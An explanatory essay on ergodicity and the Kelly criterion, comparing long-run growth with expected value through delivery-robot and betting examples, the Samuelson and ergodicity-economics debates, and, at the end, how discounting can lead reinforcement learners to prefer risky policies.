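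A delivery robot with a repair shop meets these conditions. Suppose the robot always takes the direct route, which has a 1% chance of wrecking it on each trip, and that once wrecked, it has a 10% chance of returning to work after each trip it misses. In the long run it works ten trips out of eleven and averages 10/11 × 89.1 = 81 points per trip. The safe route averages 80, so the direct route is better per trip when wrecks can be repaired this way.

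The first result gives the conditions under which the ensemble average and the time average agree at every step. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, not be locked into a fixed cycle, and start in each state as often as it would occupy that state in the long run. If one robot in eleven starts in the repair shop, the average across the fleet is 81 points from the first trip onward.

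The second result drops the condition on the starting state. If all the robots start in working order, the fleet's average is 89.1 points on the first trip and then falls toward 81, as does each robot's own average over time. Baumann and colleagues call this asymptotic ergodicity. It requires only that all runs eventually settle in the same group of connected states and are not locked into a cycle there. A fleet that delivers on every odd step and recharges on every even one would not be asymptotically ergodic, because its average would keep alternating between 90 and 0 while each robot's average over time approached 45. A small chance of staying in one of the states would break the cycle.

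If the owner closes the repair shop, a wreck becomes an absorbing state. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. This one breaks it under the stricter definition, because the fleet averages 89.1 points on the first trip while every robot's long-run average is zero. The system is still ergodic under the weaker definition, because all the robots end up in the same wrecked state and the fleet's average per trip also falls to zero. But it falls slowly, to 71 points on the 23rd trip and 33 on the 100th, so the eventual agreement between the two averages is little help to an evaluator whose test ends much earlier.

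The two averages differ permanently when runs can end up in separate regions with no way between them. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that might work in a small town or a big city, where the risk of destruction differs. Suppose the direct route is harmless in the town but eventually fatal in the city, and half of the robots go to each. In the long run the fleet averages 45 points per trip, but each robot averages either 90 or 0. A single run in the town would not reveal the danger in the city, however long it lasted, so in this case the evaluator needs many runs as well as long ones.

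Baumann and colleagues require only that an agent choosing among policies be able to leave any state and reach the region where the best policy operates, even if some policies lead into bad regions. A wrecked robot can do this only if it can be repaired.

Compounding breaks the conditions in another way. In the coin game, each round's gain or loss depends on everything the player has won or lost so far, so the reward no longer depends only on the latest step. Including wealth in the state solves that problem but creates another, because wealth never settles into a stable long-run distribution. The water level in a tank does settle into one when a controller keeps it near a set level, but the distance covered by a robot built to travel as far as possible is supposed to keep growing.

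Taking logarithms turns the multiplication back into addition. Each head adds 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth and each tail subtracts 0.511, whatever the player has at the time. The average change per round, or growth rate, is −0.053 both across many players and along one player's long run.

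## The Kelly criterion and the harm of staking too much

In the coin game, a player who stakes everything loses about 5% a round in the long run, while a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on the same coin gains about 0.6%. The Kelly criterion is a rule for staking the share of wealth that gives the highest growth rate, which is also the share that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

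Kelly (1956) arrived at the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while studying noisy communication lines. He imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. The wire sometimes transmits the wrong result. If the wire is right more than half the time, a bet at even odds is favorable, and the gambler has to decide how much to risk.

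### The stake with the highest growth rate

Suppose a bet at even odds wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and the gambler stakes a share f of current wealth in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the share of wins approaches p, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + q × ln(1 − f)

This curve rises from zero, reaches a single peak and then falls. At the peak its slope is zero:

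p / (1 + f) − q / (1 − f) = 0, which gives f = p − q

With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 60% − 40% = 20% of wealth. The growth rate is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020, or about 2% a round, so a typical player's money doubles about every 34 rounds. Larger stakes slow the growth because losses become harder to make up. It takes a 25% gain to undo a 20% loss, and a 67% gain to undo a 40% loss. At a stake of about 39% the growth rate is zero, and beyond that a typical player's wealth shrinks even though every bet is favorable.

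Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives the formula for uneven bets. If each unit staked gains b on a win and costs a on a loss, the same calculation gives

f = (p × b − q × a) / (a × b)

The numerator is the expected gain per unit staked. In the coin game b is 0.5 and a is 0.4, so the best stake is 0.05 / 0.2 = 25%. Growth is zero at a stake of 50%. When a loss costs less than the whole stake, the formula can give a stake above 100%, which means borrowing money to bet.

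### Ten rounds of the 60% bet

The table compares players who start with 1 unit and make ten bets at even odds, each with a 60% chance of winning.

| Share staked | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Players ahead | Players broke | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 63% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% | 0% | −0.2% |
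| 60% | 3.11 | 0.43 | 38% | 0% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% | 99.4% | certain ruin |

A player who stakes everything each time goes broke unless they win all ten bets. Only 0.6% of players do, and they finish with 1,024 units each, which accounts for the entire mean of 6.19 units.

If an evaluator ranks these policies by mean wealth, a larger stake always ranks higher, so the policy that ruins nearly everyone ranks first. As in the coin game, more rounds make the ranking worse. After 100 rounds, the mean is 83 million for players who stake everything and about 51 for Kelly players. Yet the chance that a player who stakes everything still has any money is less than one in 10^22.

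A real test would have a limited number of players, so the ranking would vary from one test to the next. If 100 players stake everything for ten rounds, there is a 55% chance that they all go broke, which puts the group last with an average of zero. Otherwise at least one player ends with 1,024 units, the group's average is at least 10.24, and it almost certainly comes first. An evaluator who relied on the ranking would therefore favor staking everything in nearly half of such tests.

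A contest with a high enough target also favors reckless players. Thorp points out that if a gambler must turn 1 unit into 1,024 within ten rounds, they can succeed only by staking everything each time.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly compared gamblers who each stake a fixed share of their wealth on a series of independent bets. With probability one, the gambler with the highest growth rate eventually gets ahead of any other and stays ahead. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best choice depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson later made this a central objection to the Kelly criterion.

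Kelly's proof did not cover gamblers who change their stakes as they go along, for example by betting more after a loss. In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the result to them. Breiman assumed that the gambler plays the same favorable game over and over, that the rounds are independent, that the gambler knows the odds, and that money can be divided without limit. Breiman proved two main results:

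- The Kelly gambler's wealth eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of that of any gambler with an essentially different strategy, meaning one whose expected logarithm of wealth falls further and further behind.
- For a distant enough goal, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it. For nearer goals, the Kelly gambler may take longer on average than the fastest strategy, but only by a limited number of rounds that does not depend on the goal.

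The Kelly stake also stays the same however many rounds are left. A gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth still stakes 20% in the last round, whereas the delivery robot's planner switched to the direct route for its last 11 trips. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the gambler never accepts a chance of losing everything.

An evaluator can't learn from these theorems how long the long run is. Thorp considers a bet at even odds with a 51% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly player has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 3% on the same tosses. Raising that chance to 98% takes 160,000 tosses. If the two players bet on separate tosses, it takes about 13 times as many.

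Stakes of 1% and 3% are even harder to tell apart by their growth rates, which are almost identical, but they carry quite different risks. After 10,000 tosses, a player who stakes 1% has a 7% chance of having lost money, compared with 31% for a player who stakes 3%.

### Returns that depend on each other

Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, shows that the Kelly rule also works when each result depends on earlier ones, as long as the gambler knows the chance of winning each bet given all the results so far. Applying the formula to that chance at each bet maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, with no need to plan ahead.

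For example, suppose the chance of winning is 80% after a win and 30% after a loss. The gambler still wins 60% of bets overall, and always staking 20% still grows the bankroll by about 2% a round. But losing streaks last longer. A loss is followed by four more losses 24% of the time, compared with 2.6% if the bets were independent. Ferguson's version of the rule stakes 60% after a win and nothing after a loss, which raises growth to about 12% a round.

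Dependence does more damage when it connects bets made at the same time. Thorp's formula for two independent bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, gives a stake of 19.2% of the bankroll on each and growth of about 4% a round. If both bets actually depend on the same event, the gambler has staked 38.5% on it, and growth falls to 0.1%. Ziemba and MacLean warn in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that investments tend to start moving together when markets suddenly turn bad.

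Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, argues that the Kelly stake is too large unless returns are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In Cherubini's model, the pace of market activity varies at random, which makes extreme returns more common. For a bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 6%, and the stake at which growth disappears falls from 12% to 8% in one version of the model. In another example, the best share to hold in stocks falls from 63.5% to between 37% and 46% with figures estimated from American stock indexes.

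This is consistent with Breiman's theorem, which does not require lognormal returns. Cherubini measures growth after averaging wealth over the possible paces of activity, which in the 53% example amounts to replacing the logarithm with a more cautious function. The best stake is then about 4%, two-thirds of the Kelly stake. Cherubini still assumes that returns are independent and identically distributed, so the model does not cover streaks or investments that fall together.

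### Deep losses without ruin

A gambler who always stakes a fixed share of their money below 100% at even odds never reaches exactly zero if money can be divided without limit. Real bets have a minimum size, so ruin remains possible, although Thorp notes that the chance is negligible when the minimum is tiny compared with the gambler's starting wealth. Large losses are much more common than ruin.

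The argument behind Lundberg's bound for insurers also limits the chance that a player betting the Kelly stake ever falls to a given fraction of their starting wealth. At that stake, the average of 1/wealth stays constant. In the 60% bet, for example, a win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so each round multiplies 1/wealth by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1 on average. If a player's wealth falls to a fraction x of its starting value or lower, 1/wealth has risen to at least 1/x times its starting value. Since the average stays constant, the chance of this ever happening is at most x.

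In Thorp's continuous model, wealth moves smoothly and can't jump past x, so the chance is exactly x. A Kelly player has a 50% chance of at some point being down to half of their starting wealth and a 10% chance of being down to a tenth. If the player stakes c times the Kelly amount instead, where c is between 0 and 2, Thorp's formulas give

chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1)

growth rate as a share of the maximum = c × (2 − c)

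| Stake compared with Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 0.8% | one in 10 million |
| Half | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Full | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| One and a half | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| Double | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Staking less than the Kelly amount is called fractional Kelly. A player who stakes half the Kelly amount gives up a quarter of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half of their starting wealth from one in two to one in eight. A player who stakes one and a half times the Kelly amount gives up just as much growth but faces much greater danger. Growth and safety both decline beyond the Kelly stake, so Ziemba and MacLean advise never staking more.

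These chances refer to starting wealth, but a drawdown is measured from the latest peak, and each new peak gives the player more to lose. A Kelly player who keeps betting forever will therefore repeatedly lose half of their peak wealth, even while becoming richer over time. Half-Kelly players also have such drawdowns eventually, but less often.

A good policy can look poor for decades. According to Thorp's formulas, an investor whose wealth grows at 10% a year with the full Kelly stake needs 80 years to have a 98% chance of being above their starting wealth. With half the stake, they need about 36 years, even though their wealth grows more slowly.

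### When the gambler gets the odds wrong

Suppose a gambler believes the chance of winning is 60%, but it is actually 55%. The gambler stakes 20%, twice the correct Kelly amount of 10%, and growth falls to just below zero. The expected value still rises by 2% a round, so the mean over many players would not reveal the mistake. A half-Kelly stake based on the same mistaken belief would be 10%, which gives the highest growth the bet allows.

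A mistake of this size is easy to make. Someone who estimates the odds from 100 tosses of a coin that wins 55% of the time has about an 18% chance of seeing at least 60 wins. Gamblers and investors also tend to choose the bets with the best records, and those records are probably partly due to luck. Thorp lists other reasons why real advantages are usually smaller than estimated, including competition from investors who discover the same opportunity. In a 1994 test of a sports-betting system, Thorp and a colleague kept their estimates low because overbetting does more harm than underbetting.

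Investors lose the most from errors in estimating average returns. Ziemba and MacLean cite a 1993 study by Chopra and Ziemba of how much different estimation errors reduce a portfolio's value. For investors who maximize the logarithm of wealth, compared with errors in covariances (how investments move together), errors in variances mattered about 3 times as much and errors in average returns about 100 times as much.

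The most dangerous error is to leave out a loss that has not happened yet. Suppose a bet gains 10% of the stake with a probability of 99% and loses all of it with a probability of 1%, the same hazard as on the delivery robot's direct route. The Kelly stake is 89% of the gambler's money. A gambler has a 60% chance of playing 50 rounds without a loss. If they then assume that the true loss rate is zero, the formula gives a stake of 100%. If they keep staking that much, they have an even chance of being ruined within the next 69 rounds. Applying the Kelly formula to a record that stops before the catastrophe can therefore lead a gambler to stake everything, which the formula is supposed to prevent.

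Ferguson's treatment of bets with an unknown chance of winning offers some protection against staking too much. If the gambler starts by treating every chance of winning as equally likely, 50 wins in a row imply a 51/52 chance of winning the next round. The formula then gives a stake of 79%, compared with 89% if the gambler knew the true chance. Maximizing expected wealth has the opposite effect. In Ferguson's example of a bet at even odds with an unknown chance of winning, staking everything on the first round gives a higher expected final wealth than staking nothing, even though the gambler has no reason yet to expect a win.

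If prices can jump, an investor can stake too much even with a correct estimate of the average return. Thorp applies the continuous formula to shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and gets a stake of 6.2 times the investor's wealth. He advises against borrowing that much because prices can change too suddenly for an investor to adjust. In October 1987 the American stock market fell 23% in a single day. An investor with that stake would lose 143% of their wealth in a fall of the same size.

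### Forty simulated years in the stock market

Ziemba and MacLean simulated the effect of different stakes, adapting an experiment they had run with Thorp and Zhao. Investors divided their money between American stocks, with an average return of 10.2% a year and a standard deviation of 20.3%, and government bills that paid a steady 3.9%. The full Kelly stake was 153% of wealth in stocks, with the extra 53% borrowed. The investors readjusted their holdings once a year for 40 years, and Ziemba and MacLean ran 3,000 scenarios for each of six stakes. The table shows the results for a starting wealth of 1,000.

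| Stake compared with Kelly | Mean final wealth | Ended above the start | Ended above ten times the start | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 12,110 | 100% | 57% | 2,368 |
| 0.52 | 30,937 | 99.9% | 76% | 701 |
| 0.78 | 76,574 | 98.5% | 76% | −4,970 |
| 1.05 | 182,645 | 92.6% | 70% | −133,456 |
| 1.31 | 416,383 | 80% | 60% | −6.9 million |
| 1.57 | 895,952 | 63% | 46% | −102.5 million |

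As in the ten-round game, mean wealth rises with every increase in the stake, but the share of investors who make a profit falls from 100% to 63%, and the worst result gets worse each time. Someone who chose a stake by mean wealth would pick the largest one, which left more than a third of investors without a profit after 40 years, even though stocks earned far more than bills on average.

Staking less also makes very large gains less likely. About 28% of investors near the full Kelly stake finished with more than 100 times their starting wealth, compared with 4% of those near half Kelly. An investor who cares mainly about very large gains might reasonably prefer the higher stake, despite its 7% chance of no profit after 40 years.

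The negative results come from borrowing. The formula behind the 153% stake assumes that investors adjust their holdings continuously, but the simulated investors adjusted theirs only once a year and could lose more than they owned in between. At the largest stake, a fall in stocks of about 39% in one year would wipe out an investor. With the simulation's average and standard deviation, the chance of a fall at least that large is about 0.7% in any year and about 25% over 40 years.

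## Should long-run growth replace expected value?

Anyone who ranked the six stakes in the stock market simulation by mean final wealth would have chosen the one that left more than a third of investors without a profit after 40 years. Ranking them by growth rate would have pointed to a stake near full Kelly. Supporters of growth rates draw a general lesson from cases like this one:

1. A decision-maker lives through one run, not the average of many.
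2. If the run is long enough, the policy with the highest growth rate almost surely leaves the decision-maker with the most money.
3. The decision-maker should therefore choose that policy.

A household or a lone gambler gets only one run, but a company with a thousand delivery robots has a thousand runs at once. Kelly and Breiman proved that, under certain conditions, the strategy that maximizes long-run growth almost surely ends up ahead, though the run may have to be very long. Concluding that growth should replace expected value also requires assuming that being almost surely ahead is better, however bad the remaining cases are, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

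### Samuelson's objection

The main alternative is expected utility theory. A person who follows it assigns a utility to every possible amount of wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If each extra dollar adds less utility as wealth grows, they turn down some gambles that would raise their expected wealth. Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root of wealth as a utility function in 1728. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738, and someone with logarithmic utility stakes the Kelly amount.

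Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, accepted that the growth-maximizing policy is virtually certain to end ahead over a long sequence. The fallacy is to infer that this policy is best for any finite number of periods, or even close to the best for a large number.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors whom Samuelson proposed in letters. In each round, a dollar in stock becomes either $4 or 25 cents with equal probability, while cash keeps its value. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1 divided by wealth, so she is especially averse to poverty. The table shows what happens if each starts with $1, keeps their preferred share in stock for 100 rounds and faces the same stock results.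 The last two columns give the certain sum each investor would consider as good as the gamble.

| Investor | Share in stock | Median wealth | Chance that Dick is ahead | Own policy is worth | Dick's policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 100% | $1 | 99.96% | $2.4 × 10^19 | $6.4 × 10^14 |
| Dick | 50% | $4.9 billion | – | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Harriet | 22% | $14 million | 96% | $38,000 | $1 |

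Dick will almost certainly end up richer than either of the others. But to Harriet, his policy is worth only the dollar she started with, because it leaves a small chance of ending up very poor. By her standards, the gap between their policies grows with more rounds, since each round multiplies the average of 1/wealth, which she wants to keep low, by 0.9 under her policy and by 1 under his.

Samuelson proved the same for every utility function that is a power of wealth. Among these and the logarithm, only the logarithm makes the growth-maximizing policy best. If utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the best policy doesn't invest a fixed share of wealth. It usually takes more risk than the Kelly policy when the investor is poor and less when the investor is rich.

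Samuelson returned to the point in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. He concedes in the first sentence that the growth maximizer will beat him with a probability that approaches one, but says that he acts to meet "my own tastes for risk".

An earlier Samuelson paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, tests the idea of judging a gamble by the probability of a gain alone. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, so whatever the price per game, the player's chance of being ahead approaches one as the number of games grows. But at $20 a game, it takes more than a hundred billion games before the player is more likely than not to be ahead, and the player may need a great deal of credit to keep going that long.

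### What Markowitz and Ziemba replied

Ziemba quotes two replies by Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. In one, Markowitz saw nothing wrong with saying that a portfolio does better in the long run if, with probability one, it eventually overtakes another and stays ahead forever. He granted that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose that portfolio.

The other reply changes what utility measures. Samuelson assumed that the utility of final wealth doesn't depend on how long the game lasts. If people instead care about the rate of growth they achieve, so that the difference between 5% and 6% a year matters as much over ten years as over a thousand, the Kelly rule is the best policy in the limit.

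That is a coherent preference, but nobody is obliged to have it. Samuelson called a similar criterion, the expected average compound return, arbitrary. Harriet can agree that Dick's money typically grows by 25% a round and hers by 18%, and still prefer her own policy because she cares about how much money she will have to live on rather than its growth rate.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and illustrates one with a simulation. Players started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. Of 1,000 players who bet the full Kelly stake, 87% finished ahead and 16.6% finished with more than 100 times their starting wealth, but the unluckiest finished with 18. With half the Kelly stake, 95% finished ahead and the unluckiest finished with 145, but only one in 1,000 finished with more than 100 times their starting wealth.

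For cautious investors, Markowitz and Ziemba both treat the Kelly stake as a ceiling. Tom stakes twice that amount, so his median wealth never grows. Ziemba calls this overbetting and predicts that Tom will go bankrupt. Strictly, Tom's wealth in this example fluctuates without a trend, so it will eventually fall below any positive level, but it will also rise above any level. If Tom really values money by its square root, he has calculated correctly.

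### Ergodicity economics

Ergodicity economics, a research program led by the physicist Ole Peters, is an attempt to settle the matter without appealing to tastes. Peters (2019) argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that economists wrongly replace a person's wealth with its expected value before working out how fast that wealth grows.

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) consider a person choosing between several processes that their wealth could follow. The person prefers the process whose probability of leaving them richer approaches one over time. To quantify this preference, Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth, which they call the ergodicity transformation, whose changes follow the same distribution at every step, however rich the person is. The transformation's average change per step is the same across many runs as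 along one long run, and the person maximizes that average.

If gambles add or subtract fixed sums, the transformation is wealth itself, so the person maximizes expected wealth. If gambles multiply wealth, the transformation is the logarithm, which gives the Kelly rule. Cramer's square root fits a case in between, where fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth. In this theory, the utility function depends much more on a person's circumstances than on personality. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) gives the axioms that preferences must satisfy for a unique transformation of this kind to represent them.

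A person whose utility function matches the transformation behaves the same way under both theories. For everyone else, Peters and Adamou say, "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". In their example, the coin game, a player with linear utility accepts every round, even though the utility the player experiences almost surely shrinks.

The theory is less well supported when catastrophes are possible. Peters and Adamou work with processes without jumps, whose steps, after the transformation, are independent and all follow the same distribution. A delivery robot that a single accident can destroy doesn't fit that description, because the accident is a jump and no more steps follow it.

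### The economists' criticisms

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. People can apply the theory to a decision they will make only once, and the average only ranks the options. Nobody has to receive the average, just as no die lands on 3.5. Doctor and colleagues also object that people don't simply maximize their wealth at the end of life. For example, they spend more while raising children and try to avoid temporary drops in income.

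Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories for an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe asset. A growth maximizer chooses

share in stocks = (average stock return − safe return) / variance of the stock return

An investor with a power utility function divides the growth maximizer's share in stocks by their own risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With the returns from Ziemba and MacLean's simulation, the growth maximizer puts 153% of wealth into stocks, and an investor with a risk aversion of 3 puts in 51%. Neither share depends on the length of the investment, so a longer horizon doesn't bring the two investors closer together.

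Toda's main objection is that ergodicity economics has produced too few testable predictions to count as science. This seems overstated, since Toda's own formula is a prediction that anyone can check against investors' holdings. Toda's objection about saving is stronger. People whose income changes between youth, middle age and retirement must decide how much to spend in each period, and a rule that only maximizes the growth of wealth gives them no reason ever to spend anything.

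In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answer that Ford and Kay are wrong to think the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism stands.

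Hulme and colleagues are right that people face plenty of uncertainty when they choose, but this supports Ford and Kay's argument. Peters and Adamou themselves say that the randomness disappears only in the limit of infinite time. After 10,000 tosses of Thorp's 51% coin, the Kelly player still has only a 69% chance of being ahead of the player who stakes 3%. Whether that is good enough depends on the player's preferences, specifically how much the player minds the other 31% of cases.

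### The Copenhagen experiment

If Peters and Adamou are right, people should be more cautious when gambles multiply their wealth than when gambles add to it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), using 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. They had planned for 20, but one participant fell asleep and another failed to learn the task. Peters says in *The Copenhagen experiment* that he had no part in designing or running it.

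Participants came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. On one day, they watched nine images that each added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, nine different images multiplied their money by factors ranging from about a half to about two. Once they had learned what the images did, they made 312 choices between two gambles, each with an even chance of one of two images. They didn't see the outcomes as they played. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked ten outcomes at random and applied them to the participant's money.

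The choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day. A model in which people maximize growth predicted the choices better than the usual models, in which each person has one stable utility function.

Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, dispute what it shows. Participants received only the final payout, so an economist would apply utility to that payout, not to each choice as if it paid out immediately. The experimenters also replaced results that would have ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner, so the gambles were not purely additive or multiplicative. Repeated multiplication is also harder to predict than repeated addition, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day simply because they were less sure of the odds.

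Meder and colleagues measured the growth of money inside the game, but participants also had money outside it. For someone with 100,000 kroner in the bank, the logarithm of total wealth is almost a straight line over a payout of a few thousand kroner. If that person wanted their total wealth to grow as fast as possible, they would choose almost as if maximizing the expected payout on both days. The participants' caution on the multiplicative day therefore fits the theory only if they treated the game as separate from the rest of their money.

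Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues ran a follow-up, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), in which they updated participants' wealth after every trial. They again found strong evidence that people change their risk-taking when the type of gamble changes. The immediate updates deal with the complaint about delayed outcomes, but multiplication was presumably still the harder task. Peters co-wrote the follow-up, as did Hulme, one of the Copenhagen experimenters.

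*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* describes an experiment in Brussels that added time pressure. People in a hurry chose the growth-maximizing gamble more often than others did, but only when the gambles were multiplicative. They may have had a good intuition for growth, or they may have played safe because they had no time to multiply, as Doctor and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Either way, experiments like these can show whether people maximize growth, but not whether they should.

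### Expected utility and ruin

A person can avoid ruinous bets without using growth rates. A comment in the forum discussion *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* considers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a person's money and a 49% chance of losing all of it. The bet raises expected wealth by 2%, so someone who maximizes expected wealth keeps accepting it until they are broke. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth refuses. If they start with wealth of 1, the bet's expected utility is 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, less than the utility of 1 they get by declining. The comment concludes that expected utility theory handles the problem without ergodicity economics, but adds that some utilitarians dislike risk aversion because it implies that saving more lives has diminishing value.

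The conclusion depends on the prize. If a win quadruples the money, the bet multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × √4 = 1.02, so the same person accepts it however rich they are. After 20 rounds, their chance of having any money left is about one in 700,000, but their expected utility has risen by 49%. This example supports Peters's warning in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that people can justify reckless behavior by abusing their freedom to choose a utility function.

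An upper limit on utility prevents endless gambling. Suppose the utility of w dollars is w / (w + 100), which can never exceed 1. Someone with this utility accepts the quadrupling bet only when they have less than about $53. They stop after two wins if they start with $10, and never play if they start with $100. This fits Samuelson's description of the best policy for bounded utility, which is bolder at low wealth and more careful at high wealth.

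Evaluating the final outcome also works. Someone who repeats the bet forever almost surely ends with nothing, so the expected utility of that outcome is zero, even with square-root utility. The policy looks attractive only if the evaluation stops after a finite number of rounds. For the delivery robot, whose rewards add up instead of multiplying, the expected total was enough to reject the direct route from the 23rd trip onward.

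### The infinite penalty for losing everything

A person with logarithmic utility refuses the quadrupling bet because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For the same reason, they refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin in exchange for a fortune. If they treated death the same way, they could never cross a road. They also couldn't tell a bad risk from a negligible one, because a 1% chance of ruin and a one-in-a-billion chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

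Doctor and colleagues show that the problem remains even if wealth never reaches exactly zero. In their example, a person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides their money by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. A is certain to leave the person with a thousandth of a cent, while B gives them a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because the growth rate gives enormous weight to the difference between two worthless sums. Doctor and colleagues can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds.

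One remedy is to limit the penalty. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility treats ruin as equivalent to keeping a millionth of their starting wealth, which puts it at −13.8 on the logarithmic scale. A bet gains 10% with a probability of 99.5% and ruins them otherwise. For a single round, the expected change is

0.995 × 0.095 − 0.005 × 13.8 = 0.026

so they accept. If they have to commit to 100 rounds in advance, they still accept, although they have a 39% chance of going broke. Only when the commitment reaches 122 rounds do they refuse. A finite penalty lets people take sensible small risks, but they then have to consider how often they will take them.

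### One bearer of the loss or many copies

Peters objects to averaging over many runs but accepts that the average is meaningful when the runs eventually share their resources. In the coin game, a lone player loses about 5% a round in the long run. If two players toss separate coins, pool their money after every round and split it evenly, they lose only 0.2%. Three players gain 1.6% a round, ten gain 4%, and a hundred gain 4.9%, which is almost the expected value. The players have to share during the game. In Peters and Klein's groups, which didn't, average wealth eventually shrank as fast as a single player's.

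The owner of many copies is in much the same position as the players who pool. Suppose a company needs ten trips from each of 1,000 delivery robots and has no use for them afterward. The direct route brings in about 852,000 points on average and the safe route 800,000. The robots' individual luck mostly cancels out, so a company that takes the direct route will almost certainly come within 2% of its average. It loses about 96 robots, but still does better than on the safe route as long as the loss from each wreck, beyond the missed trips, is less than about 540 points. Someone who depends on a single robot for a living might reasonably choose the safe route even for ten trips.

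The company's advantage disappears if the robots fail together. If a single software fault has a 1% chance per trip of destroying all 1,000 robots, the expected total stays the same, but the company now has a 9.6% chance of losing the whole fleet within ten trips. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, make the same distinction between risks that strike individuals separately and risks that strike everyone at once. They show that maximizing growth is equivalent to maximizing utility in the first case and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio, as Kelly's gambler does, in the second. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.)

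The losses may also fall on someone other than the owner of the copies. Suppose a company persuades 1,000 clients to play the coin game with their savings, each with a separate coin, and charges a fee on their combined wealth. After ten rounds, that wealth has probably grown by about 60%, and so have the company's fees, but about 62% of the clients have lost money.

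## How learning agents come to prefer policies that end in catastrophe

A person comparing stakes or routes can decide which average to look at, but a reinforcement learning program adjusts its policy to raise whatever quantity its designers chose. If the delivery robot learns its route this way, by trying both, ordinary training methods can teach it to take the direct route (90 points in 10 steps, with a 1% chance of a wreck) even when the run is long enough for the safe route (80 points in 20 steps) to earn more.

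### Discounting

Most of these programs maximize a discounted total. Suppose each trip's net reward arrives at the end of the trip, and every step of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor γ. Let D be the value of always taking the direct route. With probability 0.99 the robot completes the next trip, collects 90 points and has the same prospects again, 10 steps later. The value S of always taking the safe route follows the same pattern without the risk:

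D = 0.99 × γ^10 × (90 + D)

S = γ^20 × (80 + S)

| Discount factor per step | Direct route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 | Direct |
| 0.999 | 4,443 | 3,958 | Direct |
| 0.9999 | 8,100 | 39,958 | Safe |

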